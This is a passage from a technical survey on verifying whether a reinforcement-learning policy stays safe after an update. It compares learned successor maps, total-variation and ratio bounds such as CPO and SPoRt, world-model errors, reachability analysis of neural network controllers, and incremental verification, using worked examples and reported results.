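A map with smaller one-step errors in every state can still be less accurate than another map. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) proves this for value functions. With γ = 0.99, a map that is too high by 0.1 everywhere has a one-step error of only 0.001, because the prediction and its target are wrong by almost the same amount. A map whose error alternates between +0.01 and −0.01 along the agent's path has one-step errors of about 0.02. The second map's entries are ten times more accurate even though its one-step errors are about twenty times larger. In both maps, no entry is off by more than ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest one-step error. One-step errors can therefore support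 a guarantee, but they are a poor way to rank maps.

There is also some evidence that rare states have larger errors in practice. *RE-SAC* (2026), a study of bus control, grouped states by how unusual they were and compared estimated action values with the returns that followed. For two standard methods, the errors grew sharply as states became rarer. An ensemble of networks had the lowest error in every group. Its overall average error was 1,647, against 4,343 and 5,945 for the standard methods. The study measured errors in action values rather than successor maps, but networks learn both by temporal differences.

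### What low rank leaves out

The exact successor map is the inverse of a matrix, so it has full rank. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that an exact FB model therefore needs a dimension d at least as large as the number of state-action pairs. In a continuous space, no finite d is enough. If d is too small, some rewards always produce arbitrarily large errors in the optimal action values. The theorem doesn't establish that a reward for entering an unsafe state is one of these, but it rules out a general assurance that the approximation will be accurate for that reward.

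A learned successor map is likely to miss rare dangers, because leaving them out hardly affects the fit. In the example with γ = 0.9, the entry for Start to Goal is 8.08 and the entry for Start to Pit is 0.0162. Replacing the first with zero adds 65 to the squared error, while replacing the second adds 0.00026. FB training narrows this gap by dividing each entry by how common the destination is in the data. If the data have the same mix of states as runs of π', replacing the Goal entry with zero still adds about 500 times as much error as replacing the Pit entry.

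Di Ventura and colleagues compared the methods in a four-room grid with 104 states, small enough to calculate every error. As d grew, FB's error from factorization fell, but its error in learning the factors rose. Overall, the methods had total errors of similar size, but from different sources.

Training can fail even when d is large enough. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach tested FB on a system with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the successor measure and train directly against it. After 100,000 updates, the error in the density was still about 0.04. They attribute this to a circular dependency in which the policy depends on F and F has to predict that policy's visits. When they kept the policy fixed, every error measure fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 updates. These errors aren't directly comparable with ε, but they suggest that a map trained for π' alone is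 a better basis for a safety check than one trained for a whole family of policies. However, the three-state result used exact targets, which aren't available for a real robot.

### What thin data leave out

A new policy often takes actions that the old data don't contain. The learning target then uses the network's own estimate for an unfamiliar action, and later updates spread the error to other states. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) examined the successor measures FB learned for a simulated walker. Many values were negative, which is impossible for a count of visits, and others were enormous. Penalizing unfamiliar actions helped only partly, and larger networks of the same type did not improve performance. The paper's method, which keeps the policy close to the data and uses a different network design, brought most values into a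 plausible range.

These results suggest a quick first test, which is whether a learned map's densities are all nonnegative and total 1/(1 − γ). A map that fails is wrong, but passing is weak evidence of accuracy, because a map that wrongly assigns all of Pit's visits to Goal also passes.

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin et al., 2026) uses FB to estimate the ratio between how often a new policy visits each state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. The ratio is undefined for pairs absent from the data, and the paper sets it to zero there. This makes sense for choosing a policy, because the agent gets no credit for rewards estimated for those pairs. But in a safety check, it would count every unsafe state missing from the data as unreachable.

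Failures can also disappear from the data when a program ends the run at an accident and then rescales the remaining visits to add up to one. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) shows that this makes agents overestimate their chance of reaching a goal. Rescaling also hides the missing share, which a safety check needs. If the run ends at Pit, Start's entries for the four safe states under π' add up to 9.9838. Multiplying this sum by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives 0.99838, and the shortfall from one, 0.00162, is the first-occupancy entry for Pit.

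Training data that covers more states should make the map more accurate, but ordinary training may reduce coverage. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues trained a forward-backward (FB) model for a four-legged robot and found that the data narrowed towards a small range of behavior. Adding a term to discourage foot-dragging made the gait more natural but the data even less varied, perhaps because the robot could also satisfy the term by standing still. They then had the robot seek out rarely visited states. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) directs exploration towards behavior about which the model is uncertain. Either method could send a real robot over a cliff, so exploration near one should be done in a simulator, and the map's accuracy there then depends on how well the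 simulator reproduces the fall.

### Safety methods that use successor features

Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, designed SafeDSR for agents whose safety costs change. One network turns a state and action into features, and a second predicts the discounted sum of future features. Separate weights convert that sum into an expected reward Q and an expected cost K. The agent usually takes the action with the highest

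Q(s, a) − λ · (K(s, a) − b),

where b is the cost budget. The multiplier λ rises after an episode that exceeds the budget and falls after one that stays below it. When the costs change, the agent can relearn the cost weights and keep the rest.

Girstl and colleagues tested SafeDSR in a two-dimensional maze with noisy steps. Each step in a forbidden area cost 1, the budget was 5, and γ was 0.99. They trained each algorithm ten times, for 500,000 steps each time, and measured how often it reached the goal within the budget. In one room, SafeDSR succeeded about 70% of the time, and the two best methods succeeded more than 80% of the time. SafeDSR succeeded more than 60% of the time with two rooms and more than 30% with three, while no other method consistently found safe routes. The comparison favors SafeDSR somewhat, because the researchers tuned it but left most of the competing methods at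 their default settings. A successful run could also include up to five steps in a forbidden area, so these rates don't measure how often the agent avoided it entirely.

They then moved the forbidden areas. The agent began avoiding a new square area after relearning only the reward and cost weights. In a harder test, they swapped the allowed and forbidden areas, and the agent still found a way through. Features trained beforehand on random observations of the maze generally helped. Without them, retraining the whole model sometimes made performance worse, probably because the agent had little experience of the areas it had previously avoided.

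This changes U, whereas a check after a policy update has to deal with a change from π to π'. SafeDSR also has the second problem. Once the cost weights change, the agent acts differently, but the second network still predicts what the earlier policy would do after the first action, so its cost estimates are out of date. Girstl and colleagues say that retraining the full model is generally necessary if the policy changes too much.

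In *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) combine stored policies to solve a new task under a safety constraint. Their agents entered unsafe states less often than those of competing methods. They warn that ordinary generalized policy improvement does not guarantee that the combined policy respects the constraint. Their theorem bounds a weighted sum of reward and safety, so a high reward can offset a loss of safety. The bound also grows with 1/(1 − γ).

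*Stacked Universal Successor Feature Approximators for Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Cannon, Gresavage and colleagues, 2024) pairs successor features with a backup controller that corrects dangerous actions. In a simulated satellite inspection, an agent trained with the controller used up to 18 times less fuel than a standard agent. The controller provides the protection against collisions, so the result is weak evidence about how accurate the successor features are.

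No published study appears to test a successor map as a safety check after a policy update. Anisimov and colleagues study safety after updates, but their test does not use predicted visits. Such an experiment would be fairly simple on a model small enough for exact calculation. Researchers could learn a map under π, update the policy to π', relearn the map from the old data, and count how often the relearned map gives a near-zero entry for an unsafe state that π' can reach.

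## Bounds from the size of the policy change

Relearning a successor map for every new policy takes data and time, and the result may still be too inaccurate to support a safety claim. After a small update, it would be easier to keep the safety result for π and add a margin for the change. Several theorems provide such a margin from the action probabilities of the two policies, without a model of the environment. The margins are valid but usually too wide to be useful over more than a few dozen steps.

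### Counting disagreements

The total variation distance between the two policies in state s is

D(s) = ½ · Σ_a |π'(a | s) − π(a | s)|.

The distance D(s) is 0 when the two policies have identical action probabilities in state s and 1 when they have no action in common. At Start in the Corridor and Ledge example, π' moves a probability of 0.2 from Corridor to Ledge, so D(Start) = 0.2. The agent has no choice in the other states, so the distance there is 0.

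Suppose D(s) is at most α in every state. To bound the effect on the hitting probability, we can run the two policies side by side from the same start. In any state, their action probabilities overlap by 1 − D(s). We can therefore draw the two actions together so that they match with probability 1 − D(s), while each agent still follows its own policy. (This construction is a coupling.) When the actions match, we also give both agents the same next state, so the two runs stay identical until the first mismatch. The probability of no mismatch in H steps is at least (1 − α)^H, and without a mismatch either both runs enter an unsafe state or neither does. The hitting probability within H steps therefore changes by at most

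1 − (1 − α)^H.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) applies the same argument to changes in return. It explains the coupling in terms of random seeds. If both policies use the same seed, they choose the same action for at least a fraction 1 − α of seeds.

With α = 0.01 and H = 200 steps, the bound is 0.87, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to 0.002 requires α = 0.00001. No better bound is possible from α and H alone, because if π never takes a certain fatal action and π' takes it with probability α at every step, the risk under π' is exactly 1 − (1 − α)^H, which equals the bound.

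For greedy policies, D(s) is either 0 or 1, so changing the action in even one state makes α equal to 1 and the bound useless. A single network update can easily cause such a change.

A more careful count gives a tighter bound in some cases. Before the first mismatch, both agents are in the same state, one that π visits, so the change in risk is at most the sum of D(s_t) over the first H steps, averaged over runs of π. Engineers can estimate this sum by querying π' on states recorded under π. If the policies agree in every state π can reach, the sum is zero, which is the reuse rule from the exact methods. In the example, the sum is 0.2, or 100 times the true increase of 0.002, because the bound treats every trip onto Ledge as a fall.

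### The discounted version

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced the CPO algorithm that Coursey and colleagues later tested, along with a bound on expected discounted cost. For a safety check, the cost is 1 for entering an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. Let J(π) be the expected discounted cost under π, and let the advantage A(s, a) be the extra cost from taking action a in state s and then following π, compared with following π throughout. Then

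J(π') − J(π) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · E[A(s, a) + 2γε/(1 − γ) · D(s)].

The average is over the states that π visits, weighted by the discount, and the actions that π' chooses in them. ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average advantage of the actions π' chooses. The first term measures the effect of the changed decisions in states π already visits, and the second allows for π' going to different states afterwards.

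With γ = 0.9, choosing Ledge raises the expected cost by 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The new policy chooses it a fifth of the time, so ε = 0.0018. The first term is 0.0018, which is the true increase, and the second adds about 0.0065, giving a bound of 0.0083. This is far tighter than 0.2 because it accounts for how dangerous Ledge is.

But an agent that has always avoided Ledge may not have learned this. If it estimates the advantage as zero, both terms are zero and the check gives a false negative. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends the method, notes that bounds of this kind leave out errors in the estimated advantages.

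Each CPO update keeps the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old policy below a limit δ. The expected cost can then exceed its permitted level by at most √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)². With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 1,400ε, so a bound of 0.01 would require ε below 0.000007. Achiam and colleagues say that fully guaranteed updates would be too small to be practical, and offer CPO as an approximation.

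The permitted policy change shrinks as the horizon grows. According to *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026), the theory behind trust region policy optimization limits each update to a total variation distance of (1 − γ)/(8γ), which is about 0.0013 for γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, which corresponds to a safety claim with no time limit, the distance is zero, so the theory permits no change to the policy.

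Related results bound the change in where the agent spends its time. Wei (2026), in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness*, proves that the total variation distance between the discounted state distributions of π and π' is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average of D(s) under π. In the example, with γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.18, while the true distance is about 0.02. *DICE* (2026), a study of teams of language models, uses a coupling to prove a version with the largest D(s) in place of the average. That version gives 1.8 here, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1.

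The average change in the policy is much more informative than the largest change in any state, but engineers have to check which one a guarantee needs. In *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces*, Yan (2026) states a cost bound in terms of the largest change, and acknowledges that the algorithm's limits on the average change do not control the largest change.

### Limiting the ratio

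Another approach limits how much more likely π' can make any action. Suppose π'(a | s) is at most c times π(a | s) for every state and action. The probability of a whole run is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. Switching to π' multiplies each action probability by at most c and leaves the transitions alone, so a run with H actions becomes at most c^H times as likely. Adding up all the runs that enter an unsafe state gives

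risk under π' ≤ c^H × risk under π.

With c = 1.1, 50 steps and an old risk of 0.0001, the bound is 117 × 0.0001, or about 0.012. A ratio of 1.1 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.09, and at that distance the coupling bound over 50 steps would be 0.99. The ratio bound is much tighter because limiting the ratio keeps actions that were rare under π rare, so the bound scales with the old risk.

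The table shows roughly how large a change each bound allows if the old risk is 0.0001 and the new risk must stay below 0.01.

| Steps | Largest α | Largest c |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00099 | 1.58 |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 1.096 |
| 200 | 0.00005 | 1.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 1.0046 |

The ratio bound gives no limit on the risk after the update from π to π' in the example, because π never takes Ledge and no finite c covers a rise from 0 to 0.2. In the earlier variant, where π takes Ledge once in a million runs, the ratio is 200,000. Applying this ratio once, for the one decision that changed, gives the exact risk of 0.002, while applying it at both steps gives a bound of 400.

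*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) proves a form of the ratio bound that allows a different factor for each step. The theorem also covers changes in the environment. For the crumbling ledge, where a fall becomes 50 times as likely, the bound equals the true risk of 0.1.

### SPoRt in practice

SPoRt starts from a base policy that is already fairly safe and estimates its risk from trial runs. If k of N runs fail, the method finds the risk ε at which k or fewer failures would occur with only a small probability β. The true risk is at most ε with confidence 1 − β. Cloete and colleagues ran about 10,000 trials with β = 10⁻⁷ and obtained a bound of 0.009. With no failures the bound would have been 0.0016, so the base policy must have failed in some trials.

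The Projected PPO training algorithm improves performance while enforcing the limit on this ratio. At each step, the policy network proposes a Gaussian distribution over actions. A solver finds the closest Gaussian that makes no action more than c times as likely as under the base policy, and the agent draws its action from that one. This applies during training too, so the agent never acts on an unrestricted proposal. Projected PPO discourages large policy changes, as ordinary PPO does, but measures them from the previous projected policy, which keeps the network's proposals close to a permitted distribution.

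The restriction allows only small policy changes. If the projected Gaussian were wider than the base policy's, the ratio of its density to the base policy's would grow without limit for extreme actions, so it has to be narrower. For a one-dimensional action and c = 1.1, its mean can move by only about 0.09 of the base policy's standard deviation.

In the experiments, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. Running out of time counted as a violation, so these figures include the risk of timeouts as well as collisions. Because the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps, Cloete and colleagues made the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual and cut the longest permitted run from 100 steps to 21. They trained the new policy to reach the goal faster and tested it for 1,000 runs at each value of c.

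The theoretical bound rose from 0.009 at c = 1 to 1 at about c = 1.25, while the upper bound calculated from the test runs stayed at around 0.025. At c = 1.25, the theoretical bound was therefore at least 40 times too high. The test-run figure probably also overstates the risk, since 1,000 runs with no violations would still give 0.016 at the confidence level used for the base policy. At the robot's usual control rate, with about 210 steps, the theoretical bound would have reached 1 at c = 1.02.

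The guarantee also left the policy little room to improve. At c = 1.12, the average successful run fell from 14.0 steps to 13.7, a 2% reduction, while the bound on risk rose elevenfold to 0.1. With c = 100, Projected PPO reduced the average to 12.0 steps and the risk estimated from test runs was still 0.025, but the theory no longer provided any guarantee.

Cloete and colleagues explain that the bound is loose because multiplying every action probability by c makes the total c instead of 1. This excess compounds at every step. The bound is close to the true value only if π' raises the probability of the dangerous action by nearly the full factor c at each step on the way to an accident.

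### Why distance is a poor guide to danger

A large policy change may have no effect on safety. Wei proves that no distance between policies, however large, guarantees a difference in the states the agent visits. The proof uses an environment with two actions that have the same effect, so a policy that takes the first action a quarter of the time visits each state as often as one that takes it three-quarters of the time.

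But a tiny change can be disastrous in a critical state. If a robot walks along a cliff for 200 steps and an update gives it a 0.001 chance per step of stepping off, D(s) is 0.001 in each state, but the probability of a fall is 18%. An engineer who ranked the updates by their largest D(s) would rate this one as safer than the harmless one.

In SPoRt's experiments, Cloete and colleagues projected two policies onto the same base policy with the same limits. One was trained with Projected PPO, and the other was trained to drive straight at the goal with no regard for the hazard. At c = 100, the first still steered around the hazard, while the second's average path went through it and the second policy's violation rate rose substantially. Because the ratio limit was identical, the difference came from which actions each policy favored.

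Total variation and ratio bounds are still sound, and a small enough value does prove that little has changed. A large value should be treated as inconclusive. To measure danger, one also needs to know how often the agent reaches the changed state and how much worse the new action is. (Certificates over a region of network weights, which a later section covers, avoid the problem by checking the actions themselves.)

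### Sensitivity of a Markov chain

Perturbation analysis of Markov chains accounts for both of these factors. In *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems*, Su and Rosenblum (2013) studied models whose probabilities come from measurements, such as the rate at which a network loses messages. They calculate a condition number κ for each uncertain row of the transition matrix. If the absolute changes in that row sum to Δ, the probability of reaching the target states changes by at most about κΔ when Δ is small. With several uncertain rows, the bound is the sum of the κΔ terms for each row.

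For a single row, κ is the expected number of visits to the state times half the difference between the highest and lowest hitting probabilities among its possible next states. Under π', the agent visits Start once, and the possible next states have hitting probabilities of 0 and 0.01, so κ = 0.005. If the probability of moving to Ledge rises from 0.2 to 0.25, then Δ = 0.1 and the predicted increase in risk is 0.0005, which equals the actual increase.

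This is an efficient way to find the decisions that matter most, but it requires a model, and the result is an approximation for small changes. It can change the probability of a transition only if that probability is already positive, so it cannot handle the update from π to π'. Like the approximate correction to a successor map, it also misses dangers that depend on several changed decisions. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* bounds the corresponding error for discounted returns by 4γα²/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the bound is about four times the largest advantage, which can be more than the estimated change in return.

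### What an update does to a learned world model

Many agents learn a model of their environment, called a world model, and use it to plan or to evaluate new policies. A safety check could use the same model in place of P, but a policy update can make the model wrong where the check relies on it. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes two ways this happens.

The first is a lack of data. In one example, the old policy almost never enters a certain region, so errors there barely affect the training loss. The model assigns a reward of 20 to a part of that region where the true reward is negative, and a planner that relies on the model sends the agent there.

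The second involves the encoder, the part of the network that compresses observations. It may merge two states because the old policy performs equally well in both. Suppose the agent reaches the first state 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time, and a new action gives a reward of 2 in the first and −200 in the second. Exploration will mostly find the reward of 2. If the agent adopts the action without separating the states, its average return is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 200 = −0.02, even though the action is right in the first state.

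Delgrange and colleagues show that limiting the policy ratio controls both problems. If the largest ratio c is below 1/γ, the error in the model's prediction of the new policy's return is at most

(average run length) × (L_R/γ + K · L_P) / (1/c − γ),

where L_R and L_P are the model's average errors for rewards and transitions on data from the old policy, and K depends on how smooth the model is. This deals with a weakness of learned successor maps, for which a small average loss could hide a large error in a rare state. Here the average is enough, because π' cannot visit a rare state much more often than π did.

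The requirements are again strict. With γ = 0.99, c has to stay below 1.0101, whereas common PPO settings aim to keep ratios within 1.1 or 1.2. With c = 1.005, an average run length of 200 steps and zero transition error, the bound is about 40,000 times L_R. For a reward of −1 on entering an unsafe state, an average error L_R of 0.00001 would leave an uncertainty of 0.4 in the discounted risk.

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, doesn't enforce the limit strictly. It puts the model's errors into PPO's objective, which removes the incentive to move far from the old policy. In a maze built to reproduce the merged-states problem, ordinary PPO merged the two critical cells and reached a return of about 4.8, while DeepSPI kept them separate and reached about 8. DeepSPI also outperformed PPO overall on 57 Atari games with added randomness, and its transition errors were lower. When Delgrange and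 colleagues trained a policy entirely on runs generated by the model, the policy learned sensible behavior in several games, but its median score was below that of ordinary PPO. All of these tests measured reward, so they don't show how well such a model would predict a rare accident after an update.

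## Reachable sets for neural network policies

Engineers with a model of how a robot or vehicle moves can calculate where the new policy π' leads, which cannot be determined from the distance between the two policies. This works even when positions and speeds vary continuously, so that the states cannot be listed. They take a region of starting states and compute a region that contains every state the system could enter next under π'. Repeating this for each step gives a reachable set for the whole horizon. If that set contains no unsafe state and the model is right, π' is safe over that horizon.

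### Pushing a region through one step

Suppose x is a car's position relative to the center of its lane, and at each step the steering action u moves the car to x' = x + u. The car starts somewhere in [−1, 1], and any position with |x| ≥ 1.5 is unsafe. The old policy is u = −0.5x, which halves the distance to the center. After one step the car is in [−0.5, 0.5], well away from the unsafe positions.

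A simple program would raise a false alarm here. It first bounds the policy's actions over the starting region, which gives u between −0.5 and 0.5. It then adds this range to the range of positions and gets [−1.5, 1.5], which touches the unsafe states at both ends. The upper end comes from combining x = 1 with u = 0.5, but the policy takes that action only at x = −1. Everett, Habibi and How (2021) note in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that some earlier methods worked roughly this way and were far too conservative as a result.

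Splitting the starting region reduces the error. From [0, 1], the action lies between −0.5 and 0, so the next position lies in [−0.5, 1]. From [−1, 0], the next position lies in [−1, 0.5]. The union of these two intervals is [−1, 1], which is twice as wide as the true set but contains no unsafe state, so the program now correctly reports π as safe.

Now suppose that further training changes the policy to u = −2.6x. The car still steers towards the center, but it overshoots.

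| Set after one step | Old policy, u = −0.5x | New policy, u = −2.6x |
|---|---|---|
| True set | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1.6, 1.6] |
| Computed from the whole region | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−3.6, 3.6] |
| Computed from 2 pieces | [−1, 1] | [−2.6, 2.6] |
| Computed from 20 pieces | [−0.55, 0.55] | [−1.7, 1.7] |

Every computed set in the table is an over-approximation, so the program cannot miss a reachable unsafe state. Finer splitting brings the computed set for π' closer to the true set, [−1.6, 1.6], but cannot prove the policy safe because the true set contains unsafe states.

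An overlap with the unsafe states does not prove that π' is dangerous, since π's reachable set also overlapped them before the split. Proving danger requires a specific start that leads to an unsafe state, such as x = 1, from which π' moves the car to −1.6. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes the search for such counterexamples as falsification. A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that π' is safe, so it makes sense to also run a method that looks for a proof of safety.

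### Keeping the link between state and action

A better program tracks how the action depends on the state. Many policy networks consist of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. This function has a kink at zero, so when z can be positive or negative, the program bounds it with two straight lines, one never below its graph and one never above it. For z between −1 and 1, the upper line can be (z + 1)/2 and the lower line can be z.

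The old steering policy is equivalent to a small network with two ReLU units:

u = 0.5 · max(0, −x) − 0.5 · max(0, x).

Using the upper line for one unit and the lower line for the other gives

−0.75x − 0.25 ≤ u ≤ −0.75x + 0.25.

These bounds are expressed in terms of x, so the program can add x to them before it finds the extremes. The next position lies between 0.25x − 0.25 and 0.25x + 0.25. Over the whole starting region, this gives [−0.5, 0.5] without splitting, which is exactly the true set. Larger networks have many kinks, and the gaps between the lines and the true outputs add up, so some over-approximation usually remains.

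Everett and colleagues developed Reach-LP, a method of this kind for systems with linear dynamics. They tested it on a system with two state variables, position and velocity. Its controller was a network with two layers of five ReLU units, which they had trained to imitate a conventional controller. They compared Reach-LP with Reach-SDP, an earlier method that computes tighter bounds but takes longer. The excess area in the table is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus one.

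| Method | Time (seconds) | Excess area |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-LP, whole starting region | 0.63 | 848 |
| Reach-LP, 16 pieces | 9.87 | 19.87 |
| Reach-SDP, whole starting region | 20.31 | 206 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 pieces | 347.14 | 19.35 |

Reach-LP, the less computationally demanding method, gave a tighter set with splitting than Reach-SDP did without it, and took half the time. The task required the system to avoid one region and reach another within five steps. Every configuration except Reach-LP without splitting verified this, even though the tightest set was still about 20 times too large. The bounds need to be tighter when the policy brings the system closer to the unsafe region.

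### Why longer horizons cost more

With one split, the computed set for the old steering policy was [−1, 1], the same as the starting region. If the program splits the region again at every later step, it will get [−1, 1] each time. The region is therefore a certificate like the ones for finite models, and this one-step calculation proves that π is safe for any horizon.

This works only if the program splits at every step. If it splits the starting region in half once and then carries each half forward without splitting it again, the right half becomes [−0.5, 1], then [−1, 1.25], then [−1.625, 1.75]. The false alarm returns at the third step, when the real car is within 0.125 of the center. Each step makes the computed piece 1.5 times as wide, while the true piece becomes half as wide. A program that splits only at the start needs 39 equal pieces to clear the policy for 10 steps, and 2,217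 for 20 steps.

The amount of computation also rises steeply with the number of state variables. If each of six variables had to be split into 39 pieces, the program would have to process about 3.5 billion regions. Practical tools therefore split only the regions that still overlap the unsafe states, starting with the variables that affect the result most.

In Everett and colleagues' test, the over-approximation grew with the number of steps for all four methods. Their largest example was a simulated quadrotor drone with six state variables, for which Reach-LP computed sets for 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, in 4.89 seconds. Network depth affected Reach-LP's runtime much less than Reach-SDP's. With ten hidden layers of five units, Reach-LP took under 0.75 seconds and Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds.

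The quadrotor example also allowed for sensor and motion errors. The method adds the worst possible error at every step, so the errors must have known limits. Gaussian errors have no limit, so every state would be reachable and the check would be useless. Like a graph search, a reachable set doesn't show how likely an accident is.

These sets also describe the system only at separate instants, so they can miss unsafe states between steps. A fast drone could be on one side of a thin wall at one step and on the other side at the next. Engineers have to use short steps, enlarge the obstacles, or bound the motion between steps.

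### Working backwards from the unsafe states

A backward reachable set contains the states from which the policy leads into an unsafe state. Under the new steering policy, each position is −1.6 times the previous one, so the car is unsafe after one step if it starts with |x| of at least 1.5/1.6, or about 0.94. Going back another step lowers this limit to about 0.59. With enough steps, every start except 0 leads to an unsafe state. Under the old policy, the limits for one and two steps are 3 and 6, so the starts that lead to an unsafe state move farther from the starting region with each step back.

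Engineers learn more from this than from a forward search that only detects an overlap. They could still use π' for a two-step task if the car always started within 0.5 of the center, and they know which starting states to focus on in further training.

Backward sets are harder to compute for neural networks because many different inputs can produce the same output. Marzari and colleagues review methods for the smaller problem of finding every input in a region for which the network chooses an unsafe action. This set, called a preimage, covers a single decision, so a backward search over a trajectory would also have to include the dynamics and repeat the calculation at each step.

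Analyzing even one decision can take a long time. The survey reports 6,352 seconds for an exact method on VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance task. An approximate method called PREMAP took 12.8 seconds and found 90.8% of the unsafe inputs. On CartPole, the pole-balancing task, it found 75.5% in 32 seconds. These partial maps are useful for debugging, but treating all the remaining inputs as safe would produce false negatives. A sound check needs an over-approximation of the unsafe inputs. The survey describes methods that compute one, but they do not scale well to large policies.

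### One decision or a whole trajectory

Most verification tools for neural networks check one decision at a time. The engineer specifies a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and the tool determines whether any input in the region produces a forbidden output. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that must never choose to go forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if its sensor readings are slightly wrong. These checks require no model of the environment. In the survey's main comparison of tools and methods, only three entries cover several steps.

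A policy can be unsafe even if each of its decisions passes a check. For example, a reasonable rule for the car is to always steer towards the center. Both u = −0.5x and u = −2.6x obey this rule everywhere, but the second takes the car from 1 to an unsafe position, −1.6, in one step. Checking the next position as well would catch this policy, but not u = −2.2x. Starting from 1, that policy takes the car to safe positions at −1.2 and then 1.44 before it reaches an unsafe one at about −1.73.

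Marzari and colleagues make the same point about sensor errors, which can have little effect on each decision but build up over a trajectory. One-step checks are still useful after an update if engineers already know which actions are dangerous in which states. For example, if they know the states where failure is unavoidable, they only need to show that π' never chooses an action that could lead into one. This information is difficult to obtain for a continuous system.

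In the survey's version of the reachability check, a policy violates a requirement when the whole computed output set lies inside the forbidden region. That proves a violation, but a partial overlap can also contain one. The new steering policy's true output set, [−1.6, 1.6], is mostly safe, so a program that reported a violation only when the entire set was unsafe would miss the unsafe outputs. A sound program reports "safe" only when there is no overlap, and otherwise splits further or returns "unknown".

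Agents with memory are even harder to verify. A recurrent policy's action depends on a hidden state that summarizes what has happened so far, so a check has to cover every hidden state that a real history could produce. Standard methods often include hidden states that could never occur, which leads to false alarms. Transformer policies are also difficult to verify because their attention layers lack the simple piecewise-linear structure of ReLU networks.

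### A check on a navigating robot

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied reachability analysis to policies for a wheeled robot. In simulation, the robot had to use a laser scanner to cross a 10-by-10-meter area with eight obstacles. The paper's training method, VIA, limits the cost of the worst tenth of episodes instead of the average cost.

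After training, the researchers used a tool called POLAR to bound the robot's possible actions in each recorded state, assuming that every input could be wrong by up to 0.01. POLAR represents the possible outputs as a polynomial plus an error margin. The researchers then simulated nine combinations of forward speed and turning speed from within these bounds, each for one control interval. A state passed if none of the nine brought the robot too close to an obstacle.

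The bounds on the actions are guaranteed, but the collision test could miss a collision caused by an action between the nine samples. The test also covers only one control interval at a time. He et al. say it is not a formal proof of safety for the whole system.

The table shows some of their simulation results. RCPO and SAC-Lagrangian limit the average cost in different ways, while TD3 does not account for cost.

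| Training method | Episodes with a collision | Average cost | States that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIA | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |
| RCPO | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| TD3 | 15.0% | not given | 98.4% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |

He and colleagues emphasize that RCPO had the lowest average cost but a lower pass rate than VIA, and they conclude that reachability analysis finds risks that the average cost does not show. That may be true, but the pass rate is a poor predictor of collisions. TD3 had a higher pass rate than RCPO and almost four times as many collisions. Even in the episodes where VIA's robot crashed, 94.4% of the states passed.

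In 500 trials on a physical robot, VIA's collision rate rose to 8.0%, nearly five times the rate in simulation, while the pass rate was almost unchanged at 99.2%. He and colleagues see the steady pass rate as evidence that the safety margins carried over to the real robot. It seems at least as likely that the test behind the pass rate missed whatever caused the extra collisions, such as the motor delays they mention.

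Averaging over states also hides dangerous failures. Trajectories averaged about 90 states, so one failed state lowers a trajectory's pass rate by only about one percentage point, even though it may be enough to cause a crash. After a policy update, examining each failed state would be more informative. Engineers would also need to record new trajectories, because those from π may omit states that π' visits.

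The analysis took 2.5 seconds per state, or 3.8 minutes per trajectory, with ten processor threads. To make this possible, He and colleagues used policy networks with only 26 units per hidden layer.

### What carries over when the weights change

Verifying from scratch after every update wastes work if the old and new networks are similar. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduced IVAN, a tool that reuses the way an earlier proof divided the problem. It builds on branch and bound, in which the program computes a bound, splits the problem if the bound is inconclusive, and repeats this for each part. The program can split the input region, or it can split a ReLU unit into two cases, one where the unit's input is negative and one where it isn't. The unit is linear in each case, so the bound becomes tighter. A network with m ReLU units has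 up to 2^m combinations of cases, so the choice of which units to split matters a great deal.

IVAN stores these splits as a tree. For the new network, it starts from the old tree's leaves instead of from the whole problem. It also removes splits that helped little and changes the order in which it considers new ones. In a small example in the paper, a proof from scratch takes nine bound calculations. Reusing the old tree reduces this to five, and pruning the tree first reduces it to three.

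Reusing an old tree affects only IVAN's running time. IVAN recalculates the bounds with the new weights, and the parts of the tree together always cover the whole problem, so an outdated tree cannot produce a false negative. Reusing an old successor map is much riskier because its outdated numbers become part of the answer.

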